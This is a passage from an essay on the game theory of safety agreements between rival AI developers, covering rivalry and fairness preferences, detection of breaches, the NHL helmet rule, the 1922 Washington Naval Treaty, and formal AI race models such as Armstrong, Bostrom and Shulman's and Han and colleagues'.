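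All this assumes that punishment lasts forever. Taylor considered that a less plausible threat than punishment for a limited time, but rivalry especially weakens limited punishments. Suppose both developers skip testing for three rounds after a breach and then resume the agreement. Selfish developers will keep the agreement if their discount factor is at least 0.54, hardly more than before. With a rivalry weight of 0.5, a developer gains 3.5 from a breach and loses only 1 in each round of punishment, so three rounds can't deter it even if it is perfectly patient. Deterrence would take at least four rounds, and with four the discount factor would have to be at least about 0.95.

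Tit-for-tat, in which each developer copies what the other did last time, is also more demanding than permanent punishment. A developer can skip testing in one round, test alone in the next to restore cooperation, and then repeat. With these payoffs, Taylor's condition for deterring this cycle gives a threshold of 0.67 for selfish developers and 0.88 for developers with a rivalry weight of 0.5.

Goodwill lowers the threshold δ*, to 0.33 at α = −0.25 and to zero at α = −2/3. But once a developer values its rival's payoff at more than a quarter of its own, the threat of permanent punishment becomes hard to believe, because the developer would rather keep testing after a breach than stop testing too. A credible alternative is for the victim to skip testing from then on while the original cheat tests alone. With this punishment, the threshold for developers that value a rival's payoff at half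 their own is 0.2, still far below the 0.5 for selfish firms.

### Disliking a gap

Some people who compare themselves with others don't want to be ahead. Fehr and Schmidt modelled this inequity aversion in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). With two people, a person's utility is their own payoff, minus *a* for each unit by which they are behind, minus *b* for each unit by which they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind is at least as unpleasant as being ahead, so *b* is no larger than *a*. A person with a *b* of 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. With a *b* of 1, they would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought very implausible.

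In the testing example, the payoffs are equal when both developers test and when both skip, so inequity aversion changes neither R nor P. A developer that skips testing alone is ahead by 5, and its utility falls to 5 − 5*b*. The threshold becomes

δ* = (2 − 5b) / (4 − 5b).

This is 0.33 when *b* is 0.2, and it reaches zero when *b* is 0.4. A developer that dislikes being ahead that strongly has no reason to cheat, even in a single round, if it expects the other to test. Unlike goodwill, inequity aversion doesn't weaken the threat of punishment, because a developer that hates being behind won't go on testing alone.

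Duffy and Munoz-Garcia (2012), in *Patience or Fairness?*, find that concern for fairness can substitute for patience in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also find that players can cooperate in more circumstances if they know one another's preferences. A firm may therefore make an agreement easier to keep by showing that it does not want to dominate, though it is hard to say what would count as evidence of this.

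How a firm cares about its relative position therefore matters more than whether it does. A weight of 0.4 on the rival's payoff raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.73, while the same weight on being ahead lowers it to zero. Survey evidence that managers "care about how rivals are doing" would be consistent with either kind of concern.

The benefit also depends on the firms starting out equal. Suppose B has a permanent advantage worth 2 a round, whatever either firm does, and A has an *a* of 0.5 and a *b* of 0.2. While both keep the agreement, A is behind by 2, which it dislikes. If A breaks the agreement, it moves ahead by 3 for a round, which it dislikes less. A's threshold is 0.55, compared with 0.33 if the two had started out equal and 0.5 if A had been selfish. The dislike of inequality that helps equal firms keep an agreement can therefore lead a firm that is behind to break it.

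Fehr and Schmidt believed that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make *b* negative. They left these people out of their model because including them would have had almost no effect on equilibrium behaviour in the experiments they studied. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the model can't be used to show that rivalrous people are rare.

### Rivalry when the payoffs can change

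The testing example keeps the money payoffs fixed and changes only how the firms value them. In a real market, rivalrous firms would also compete harder after an agreement broke down, which would make the punishment harsher. Economists have studied this in models of collusion, in which firms agree to restrict output and keep prices high. Collusion harms customers and a safety agreement is meant to protect them, but both require each firm to hold back while its rival does the same.

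The usual starting point is the Cournot model, in which two firms each choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Let the profit on each unit be 12 minus total output. If the firms collude, each produces 3 and earns 18. If one cheats, it does best by producing 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and leaves its rival with 13.5. If both compete, each produces 4 and earns 16. The threshold is (20.25 − 18) / (20.25 − 16) = 9/17, or about 0.53.

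Now give both firms a rivalry weight of 0.5. A cheat produces 5.25 instead of 4.5. It earns less than a selfish cheat, 19.69, but it pushes its rival down to 11.25, and for this firm that is worth the sacrifice. Once the agreement has collapsed, each firm produces 4.8 and earns only 11.52. So the punishment is indeed harsher in money. The threshold still rises, to 0.61, because the increase in temptation is greater. This is the effect that Matsumura and Matsushima found. With linear demand and constant costs, as here, the formula is

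δ* = (3 − α)² / [(3 − α)² + 8(1 − α)].

| Rivalry weight α | δ* in the testing example | δ* in the Cournot duopoly |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moderate rivalry does much less damage to cooperation in the Cournot market than in the testing example, partly because the punishment is harsher and partly because a firm that cheats takes only some of its rival's profit. In the testing example, when only one developer skips testing, its rival gets nothing. How much rivalry an AI safety agreement can withstand therefore depends considerably on how much a breach would hurt the firm that kept its word.

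*Oligopoly Theory (4)*, a set of University of Tokyo lecture slides, gives several reasons why a firm might behave as if it had a rivalry weight, including envy, status and the job market for managers. Some firms also tie managers' pay to rivals' results. It also notes that with a weight of 1, two firms are enough to drive the price down to cost, as if the market had countless sellers. But fierce competition doesn't by itself make collusion unstable. If firms compete on price and sell identical products, a firm that cheats can take the whole market, and the punishment is zero profit. This gives a threshold of 0.5, slightly below the Cournot figure.

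Later papers have qualified the result. Tsukahara (2017), in *Collusion stability in a differentiated Cournot duopoly with payoff interdependence*, considers products that are not identical. Making them more similar always destabilises collusion if firms care only about their own profit, but may stabilise it if they care about profit relative to the rival's. In a standard linear version of the model with a rivalry weight of 0.5, for example, the threshold falls from 0.63 when the products are half-substitutes to 0.61 when they are identical. For selfish firms, it rises from 0.51 to 0.53. This is an exception to the usual view that similar products make collusion less stable, but rivalry still raises the threshold in both cases.

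*Collusive Stability with Relative Performance and Network Externalities* (2024) reports that more concern with relative performance makes collusion more stable, rather than less, when network effects are above a certain threshold. A network effect exists when a product is worth more to each customer the more other people use it. According to the paper, the concern with relative performance then strengthens the punishment for cheating more than it increases the temptation to cheat. However, the paper's own output formula gives the firms negative output in the punishment phase whenever the network effect is above that threshold. It is hard to see what market that could describe, so although AI products could well have network effects, the result is a poor reason to expect rivalry to help.

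### Leads that outlast the punishment

In these models, a cheat keeps no advantage once punishment begins. Suppose instead that skipping testing once gives a developer a lasting lead, which adds L to its payoff in every later round and takes L from its rival's. For selfish developers, the threshold becomes 2/(4 − L), which rises from 0.5 with no lead to 0.67 when L is 1. When L is 2, the threshold reaches 1, because the cheat does as well under permanent punishment as it did under the agreement.

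With rivalry, a smaller lead is enough to break the agreement, because a firm that cheats values its rival's lasting loss as well as its own lasting gain. The agreement fails, however patient the firms are, once the lead L reaches 2(1 − α)/(1 + α). This threshold is 1.2 when the rivalry weight α is 0.25 and 0.67 when α is 0.5.

Fearon treats this as the core of the relative-gains problem. If current dealings change future bargaining power, retaliation may no longer hurt the party that cheated, so strategies like tit-for-tat can fail. The calculation also supports Powell's view that rivalry can come from circumstances. A selfish developer that expects a lasting lead worth 1 has the same threshold as one that expects no lasting lead but has a rivalry weight of 0.29. An observer who saw only that both needed a lot of reassurance couldn't tell them apart. Making leads easier to reverse, for instance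 by giving the victim of a breach access to the cheater's results, would remove the first developer's reason to cheat but only part of the second's.

Parties that fear a rival's lasting lead may try to protect themselves, but this can make an agreement harder to sustain. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, states can agree to limit their arms only up to a point, because each must still deter an attack. Arming makes peace less valuable to a state, so it has less to lose from war and its neighbours need more arms to deter it. A developer might similarly keep a more capable model in reserve in case its competitor cheats. If that reserve lowers each developer's payoff by 0.5 a round while the agreement lasts, and by nothing afterwards, the threshold for selfish developers rises from 0.5 to 0.63. With a rivalry weight of 0.5, it rises from 0.78 to 0.83.

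### Breaches that stay hidden

So far each developer has learned of a breach after one round. Fearon's model allows for slower discovery. If r is the discount rate and Δ is the time it takes to detect a breach, the agreement holds only if

e^(−rΔ) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right-hand side is the same threshold as before. The left-hand side is the present value of a payoff that arrives when the breach is discovered.

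If selfish developers value a payoff a year away at 0.8 of its value today, the agreement can survive a detection delay of up to 3.1 years. With a rivalry weight of 0.5, the limit falls to a little over one year. If developers expect the contest to be decided soon and value next year's payoffs at only half of today's, the limit is one year for selfish developers and just over four months for those with a rivalry weight of 0.5. For comparison, a developer could presumably use a model internally for several months before any outsider knew what it could do.

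Detection is also uncertain. If an inspector has only a 50% chance of catching a breach in any round, and a developer that isn't caught can keep breaching, the threshold rises to 0.67 for selfish developers and to 0.88 for those with a rivalry weight of 0.5. More patience can make up for a low chance of detection as long as the inspector never accuses an innocent developer.

False accusations are harder to deal with. If every accusation ends the agreement, honest developers have less reason to protect it, because it will probably collapse at some point anyway. For the agreement to hold, even among perfectly patient developers, the inspector must then be at least 1/(1 − δ*) times as likely to accuse a cheating developer as an honest one, where δ* is the threshold under perfect detection. For selfish developers that ratio is 2, so an inspector who wrongly accuses honest developers 10% of the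 time must catch at least 20% of breaches. The same inspector must catch 45% if the rivalry weight is 0.5, and 95% if it is 0.75. The developers could keep the agreement alive after a mistake by making punishments temporary, but rivalrous developers are deterred only by long punishments, and honest developers would have to endure one after every false accusation.

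## Limits that leave the ranking unchanged

In the models so far, a firm that cares about its standing is a worse partner than one that doesn't. But concern for standing can also be the reason to want an agreement. If firms take risks only to get ahead of one another, and all of them take the same risks, nobody gets ahead and everybody is in more danger. Those firms would gain from a limit that applied to all equally. Firms that didn't care about being ahead would need such a limit less, because they would have less reason to take the risks.

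### Hockey helmets

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) used an example from professional ice hockey. After Teddy Green suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick in 1969, *Newsweek* asked why players still didn't wear helmets. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, others feared ridicule, and the star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. One player said it was foolish to play without a helmet, but he did so "because the other guys don't". He thought that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, said after seeing Green's injury that he would wear a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling notes that he still played without one.

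A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, but if nobody wears one, these advantages cancel out and only the extra injuries remain. Schelling later told Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, that this was a case in which everyone might wish to be forced to do what they wouldn't do on their own.

The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, but only for players who signed their first professional contract after June 1 of that year. Players already in the league gave up nothing. *Helmet holdouts* (Barry, 2019) recounts that they could opt out by signing a waiver, and that the last bareheaded player retired in 1997.

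It is unclear how many players wanted the rule. The economist Robert Frank wrote in a 2005 *Taipei Times* column that hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret, but he cited no ballot. Schelling's evidence is the remark in *Newsweek*. The Leafs Nation's *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* quotes players who disliked the change, including Doug Wilson, who thought he played better without a helmet.

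The dilemma may also have been milder than Schelling's account suggests. In the season before the rule, 70% of players already wore a helmet, according to a joint statement by the league and the players' union quoted in Hockey Blog in Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020). Nobody would have worn one voluntarily if going bareheaded had been every player's best choice whatever the others did. In 1992 the league made helmets optional again, hoping that television viewers would recognise its stars. The Hockey News' *The NHL's five most memorable gimmicks from the 1990s* reports that five veterans were already playing without one, and that only one other player went without in regular games, for between three and ten of them.

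By then players evidently didn't need to be forced to wear helmets. Schelling had pointed out that a rule can change people's payoffs simply by existing. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. The hockey rule may have worked mainly by ending the embarrassment and starting a habit. That is encouraging where embarrassment is the obstacle, but we can learn little from it about agreements that a party could profit from breaking.

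### Goods that only some can have

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" for things that stay scarce however rich a society becomes, such as a house with an unspoiled view or a job at the top of an organisation. He compared competing for them to standing in a crowd where everyone is on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. First place among AI developers is a positional good, whether a firm wants it for profit or for its own sake.

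Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, defines positional goods slightly differently, as those whose value depends most on what others have. Frank reports that most people say they would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most say they would choose four weeks of holiday where others get six over two weeks where others get one. Housing is therefore more positional than holidays, and Frank concludes that people spend too much on houses and take too little time off.

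This difference between the two goods causes the waste. Frank compares it to an arms race, in which countries spend too much on weapons because being less well armed than a rival is worse than being less well fed. He argues that if relative position mattered equally for weapons and domestic consumption, there would be no arms race, because the appeal of having more weapons would be offset by the drawback of consuming less than the rival. By the same reasoning, AI developers will neglect safety if they mind falling behind in capability more than falling behind in safety. Competing to be seen as the safest company could in principle correct this, but only for safety work that outsiders can observe.

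Frank's preferred remedy for consumers is a tax. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?* he compares it to a pollution charge, arguing that one person's spending does real harm to others and doesn't just hurt their feelings. A family that spends less on housing than its neighbours may have to send its children to a worse school, even if it feels no envy.

Schelling told Steelman that he thought Frank "overdoes it" about how much American consumers lose in this way. A similar doubt applies to AI. A developer that works faster improves its rank, but it also gives customers a useful product sooner, and a limit on all developers would delay that benefit.

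### Four more weeks of testing

Suppose developer A will finish its next model two weeks before developer B. Each week of lead adds 1 to the leading developer's payoff and subtracts 1 from the other's. Four more weeks of testing would add 3 to a developer's payoff, which is the reduction in expected accident losses minus the loss from waiting. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B tests | B skips |
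|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 2, −2 | −2, −1 |
| **A skips** | 3, −6 | −1, −5 |

If both test, A is still two weeks ahead and each developer is better off by 3 than if both skip. An agreement that only A should test would be much harder to reach, because A would fall from two weeks ahead to two weeks behind, losing 4 to save 3.

But either developer can gain by breaking the agreement to test. If A skips testing while B tests, A's lead grows from two weeks to six and its payoff rises from 2 to 3. If B skips testing while A tests, B moves into first place and its payoff rises from −2 to −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so Schelling thought an agreement of this kind would need enforcement, or some way to make each party's choice depend on the others'.

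Let *w* be the value of a week's lead. The agreement is worth 3 to each developer whatever *w* is, because it leaves the lead unchanged. The gain from skipping alone is 4*w* − 3. If *w* is below 0.75, each developer would rather test even if the other doesn't, so they don't need an agreement. They need one only when *w* is above 0.75, so their concern for the lead creates the demand for a limit.

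The same concern makes the limit harder to keep. Suppose the two developers face this choice with every new model, A always starts two weeks ahead, and after a breach both skip testing forever. The critical discount factor is then

δ* = (4*w* − 3) / 4*w*.

This is 0.25 when a week's lead is worth 1, 0.63 when it is worth 2 and 0.81 when it is worth 4. A developer that cares intensely about leading is as willing to sign as one that cares moderately, but needs much more patience to keep its word. A penalty like Frank's tax would have to exceed 1 to deter a single breach when *w* is 1, and 5 when *w* is 2. Someone would also have to detect the breach, which is harder than seeing who is wearing a helmet in a hockey rink, because a developer could claim to have begun testing four weeks before it did.

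The result is different if developers care only about who is first, not by how much. A then gains nothing by skipping if B tests, but B can still take first place by skipping. If A started more than four weeks ahead, B couldn't overtake it this way, and neither would have a reason to cheat. A limit shorter than the gap between two such rivals could therefore be self-enforcing, but closely matched developers are harder to hold to an agreement.

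The helmet argument assumes that developers share an interest in safety, so each cares about its place in the race but doesn't mind its rival being safe. A hockey player can likewise want to win without wanting his opponent to fracture his skull. A developer that put a rivalry weight of 1 on everything its rival gains, including fewer accidents, would still gain nothing from the agreement.

### Which ranking stays the same

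A follower may object that the limit would freeze its position. The four-week delay doesn't do this by itself, because B can still work faster than A and catch up later. A cap on each firm's computing power in proportion to what it has now would restrict B more. Suppose that B expects to draw level with A if neither firm accepts a limit, and that the agreement would keep B two weeks behind. If a week's lead is worth *w*, the agreement is worth 3 − 2*w* to B, which is 1 when *w* is 1 but −1 when *w* is 2. A gains 3 + 2*w*, so it could offer B better terms and still benefit. A single ceiling on model capability would let followers catch up while the leader waited at the ceiling, so the leader might refuse instead.

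Each firm cares about how its position under the agreement compares with the position it expects without one. A limit that preserves the current ranking can therefore seem like a loss to a firm that expects to rise and a gain to one that expects to fall.

Leaders also worry about competitors outside the agreement. Suppose a third developer, C, is three weeks behind A and refuses to join. If A and B each wait four weeks, C releases a week before A. If A values its lead over C as highly as its lead over B, it loses 4 to C and saves 3 from testing, so it is better off without the agreement. Amodei's worry about the American lead over China has this form. Schelling's analysis centers on the smallest group that gains by restraining itself even if nobody else does. For some problems no such group exists. He notes that if enough whalers hunt without limit, the others can't gain by holding back,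 however many of them agree to.

Parties may also shift their efforts to something the limit doesn't cover. In *Regulatory Protective Measures and Risky Behavior*, Chong and Restrepo (2017) compared hockey players who always wear a visor with players who wear one only in leagues that require it, and found that players take more risks when the rules force them to wear one. Two of the last players without helmets told Barry that opponents were more careful with their sticks around an unprotected head, though neither was a neutral observer. A developer that must test for four weeks might make up the time by cutting its security work, so even an agreement that everybody keeps could reduce the danger by less than its terms suggest.

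### Ten, ten and six

The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had to negotiate the ranking itself. The United States and Japan had continued large shipbuilding programmes after the First World War, and Britain felt forced to match them. At a conference that opened in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that all three stop building capital ships (battleships and other large warships) for ten years and scrap those under construction. Their total tonnage of these ships would then stay in the ratio 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

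Japan's navy wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60%. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, it calculated that it needed at least 70% of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy's estimate was much the same, so the Americans wanted Japan to have less. Both sides could gain from spending less on ships, but any change in the ratio that made one side safer put the other in more danger.

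They also disagreed about what the existing ratio was. The Japanese delegation counted the fleets already at sea and put Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 : 100 : 70.5. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* gives Japan 55% of the American total at the start of the talks. A proposal to preserve the existing ratio could therefore support either side's demand, depending on which ships were counted.

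The bargaining extended to single ships. Japan insisted on keeping a new battleship, the *Mutsu*. In the compromise that Naval Gazing (2018) describes, Japan kept it and scrapped an older ship, while the Americans finished two more battleships and the British could build two new ones. The treaty was meant to stop battleship building, but it allowed these four ships to preserve the balance. In return, the Americans and British had to scrap six older ships.

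The final treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. France and Italy took part because Britain had feared being the only European power under a limit. The parties also promised not to sell or give warships to other navies, and not to build outsiders any ships that exceeded the treaty's limits on size and guns. These promises prevented outsiders from exceeding the limits by buying ships, but couldn't stop a country with its own shipyards from building them.

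Britain, long the leading naval power, accepted equality with the United States because it feared that a continued race would leave it third. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned similarly. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he saw a treaty would also shrink the American fleet. The American economy was more than five times the size of Japan's, so 60% of American tonnage was probably better than Japan could expect from an unlimited race. Katō also obtained a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including American ones. This compensated Japan for its lower tonnage by making it harder for the American navy to operate near Japan.

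The treaty limited the size and guns of individual cruisers but not their total number, and the powers soon began competing to build them. They met again in London in 1930 to limit cruisers and other smaller ships. In the resulting *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps), they also agreed not to start building any replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936.

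The limits on capital ships lasted about fourteen years, partly because a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide. They ended when Japan no longer accepted its rank. Katō had overruled the naval officers who objected to the ratio, but he died in 1923, and opponents in the navy began to challenge the treaty in 1930. In 1934 Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain, and both refused. That December Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

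## Mathematical models of AI races

In the examples so far, developers choose whether to test a model, and they usually face that choice repeatedly. Other researchers treat AI development as a race that ends when one developer wins. Each developer chooses how careful to be, and a careless winner can cause a disaster for everyone, including itself. Agreements work differently in such a race because nobody can punish a cheat after it ends.

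### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*, however careful the losers were.

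In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity. At *e* = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's success.

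Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower is indifferent when

*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

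The leader's safety is Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is at least *e*, because more caution would lose it the race and less would be a needless risk. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula. For a lead of 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

A follower with an enmity of 1 gets nothing if the leader wins, so it would accept almost any risk of disaster for a chance to win. The leader has to cut its own safety precautions until the follower couldn't overtake it even by taking none.

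Low enmity doesn't help if the teams are exactly level, because Δ/*e* is then zero for any positive *e* and neither team takes any precautions. The highest score always wins in this model, so a team can beat an equal by cutting safety slightly, and the two undercut each other until neither has any safety left. Extra teams make a close rival more likely. With *e* and μ both at 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

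Both teams would usually gain from an agreement to take full precautions. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5, and the leader would still win. But the follower could get almost 0.7 by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.7 and overtaking. The leader's only defence is to notice during the race and cut its own safety too, which would return both teams to the outcome without an agreement, where the follower gets 0.3. So the follower will keep the agreement only if it expects the leader to notice in time. A follower with an enmity of 1 has no reason to sign honestly, because it gets nothing from the leader's success.

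### What enmity mixes together

Enmity, *e*, includes anything that makes losing worse than winning, not just hatred. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, name two sources: an existing rivalry between states, and a technology that gives the winner a large advantage. Even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners to build a slightly better fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm.

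A firm can therefore have high enmity without ill will. If second place earns half as much as first, *e* is 0.5 for a firm that cares only about profit. If both firms instead have a rivalry weight of 0.5, winning is worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and losing is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is no better than a disaster. Enmity rises to 1, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead cuts its safety from 0.6 to 0.3.

A team may distrust its rival in two ways. It may fear what even a careful winner would do with its power, which raises *e* directly. Or it may doubt that the leader's precautions work. If a follower with a true enmity of 0.5 thinks the precautions are only half as effective as the leader claims, it expects half as much from letting the leader win and behaves as if its enmity were 0.75.

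### A promise to share the winnings

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a clause to Armstrong's model. The clause narrows the gap between winning and losing because the winner keeps less and the losers benefit somewhat from the causes that receive the money.

How far it shrinks depends on how much the firms value those causes. Let *d* be 0 if a firm values a donation as much as keeping the money, and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. If the winner must give away a share τ, the firms behave as if their enmity were

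*e*(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

With a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 0.5 and a *d* of 0.2, a pledge of about 45% lowers the effective enmity to 0.3, which is just low enough for full safety. The leader loses 9% of the value of its prize but is certain to avoid a disaster, so its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.91. The follower's rises from 0.3 to 0.64. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without the pledge would only lose by signing. Making the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined would protect the firms that sign.

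*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* also reports that firms rarely want to withdraw from the clause once they learn one another's capabilities. But this finding compares having the clause with having none only during the race. After the race, the winner has nothing more to gain from the pledge and might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

The calculation also treats the prize as divisible, which is true of profits but not of first place. If 0.4 of an enmity of 0.5 comes from wanting to be first, even giving away all the profit can't bring enmity below 0.4. The leader's safety in the example would then reach 0.75 at best.

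### Copying whoever does well

The teams in Armstrong's model work out their best choice in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models developers as copying more successful competitors. This approach comes from evolutionary game theory, which biologists use to study how behaviour spreads through a population.

One hundred developers race in pairs. Each step of a race brings a small benefit, and the first developer to finish all the steps wins a much larger prize. A safe developer takes precautions that reduce its payoff at each step. An unsafe developer skips them and moves faster, at 1.5 times the speed in the main example, but it risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. At each step, someone may also discover the unsafe work, and the developer then earns nothing for that step.

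Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others reciprocate by playing tit-for-tat, starting out safe.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the small benefits along the way, so the table leaves those benefits out. It shows the first developer's average payoff per step, assuming a 60% risk of a setback and a prize worth 1 for each step of a safe race.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
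|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. More generally, when the speed advantage is 1.5, developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe once the risk exceeds 33%, but safe behaviour spreads by imitation only once the risk exceeds 78%. At risks between 33% and 78%, imitation leads developers to work unsafely, which leaves them all worse off.

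The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk reaches 67%. At 70%, cutting corners against a safe rival earns 0.45, less than the 0.5 from being safe. Unsafe behaviour still spreads, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. The game is now a stag hunt, and being safe is a bad bet for a developer that doesn't know whether its rival will be safe.

Reciprocity doesn't solve the problem in a short race. A reciprocating developer is safe for the first step, sees that its rival was not, and is unsafe from then on. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival keeps its early lead and wins the prize, and retaliation barely reduces its payoff. In a long race, the benefits along the way are worth more than the final prize, and a developer that retaliates from the second step protects its share of nearly all of them. At the same 60% risk, Han and colleagues find that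 safe and reciprocating developers take over when the race is long. Reciprocators do better than always-safe developers against unsafe ones when unsafe behavior is unlikely to be discovered.

Han and colleagues warn that safety rules could do harm in a short race when the risk of a setback is below 33%, because developers then earn more on average if they all cut corners. But that average counts only the developers, and rules may be worthwhile at a much lower risk if a setback also hurts customers or bystanders. The assumption that developers imitate one another is also strange for the most dangerous systems, since they could hardly learn from each other's mistakes if the first serious one ended the race for everyone.

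### When it helps to know a rival's strength

The formula Δ/*e* applies when each team knows every team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams. A higher μ means capability matters more relative to cutting corners in deciding who wins.

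| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

If a team knows only its own capability, it cuts corners when it is weak. A weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, so disasters become rare when μ is high. If teams know everyone's capability, even a strong leader cuts corners when its rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information is generally dangerous, though at low enmity it can be safer for teams to know each other's capability than only their own.

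Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this conclusion depends on the best performer always winning. In their version the leader has only a better chance, equal to

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores. They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's.

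More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6, and safer for each to know only its own when *m* is above 6. When luck matters enough, teams that know they are evenly matched stop undercutting each other on safety. Teams that know they are far behind also have less reason to take risks.

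The case for secrecy is weaker than this may suggest. In the same example, at the extreme where the best performer always wins, Armstrong's formulas give a 49% chance of disaster whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as the technology matures and its developers see more clearly what it takes to succeed. So openness probably helps most early on.

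The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This example shows how a false belief about a rival's lead can speed up a race, but it is weaker evidence about safety, since the Americans were building more missiles and not necessarily more dangerous ones.

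These results all concern what rivals know about each other's capability, whereas a safety agreement mainly requires them to know about each other's conduct. An inspector could in principle confirm that a company had done its safety testing without revealing how capable its model was. In practice this may be hard, because safety tests often measure what a model can do.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's work is equally dangerous, a team's precautions may end up protecting its rival's success. When enmity is 0.9 and teams know nothing about capabilities, they then choose a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count, unless the danger is so small that they would take full precautions anyway.

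### Bargains between a leader and a follower

In Armstrong's model, a bigger lead always makes the race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), a bigger lead can make it more dangerous. Two states gain knowledge over time, and each can deploy a technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A follower that is far behind, or that doesn't much mind losing, waits. But a capable follower with high enmity may deploy a dangerous version early, because that is its only chance to win. In that case, the danger falls if the follower catches up. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also links unsafe choices to being behind.

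Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the total danger. If it makes a risky version of the technology somewhat safer, a state that would have waited may decide to deploy it. Beyond a certain point, however, further safety improvements reduce the total danger. Rivals that share safety research without agreeing on when to deploy could therefore end up taking more risk, at least for a while.

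An agreement might keep the follower from gambling if it offers something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also preliminary, describes a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave states access to civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. The leader and the follower are both pursuing transformative AI and make smaller discoveries along the way. Under the bargain, the follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

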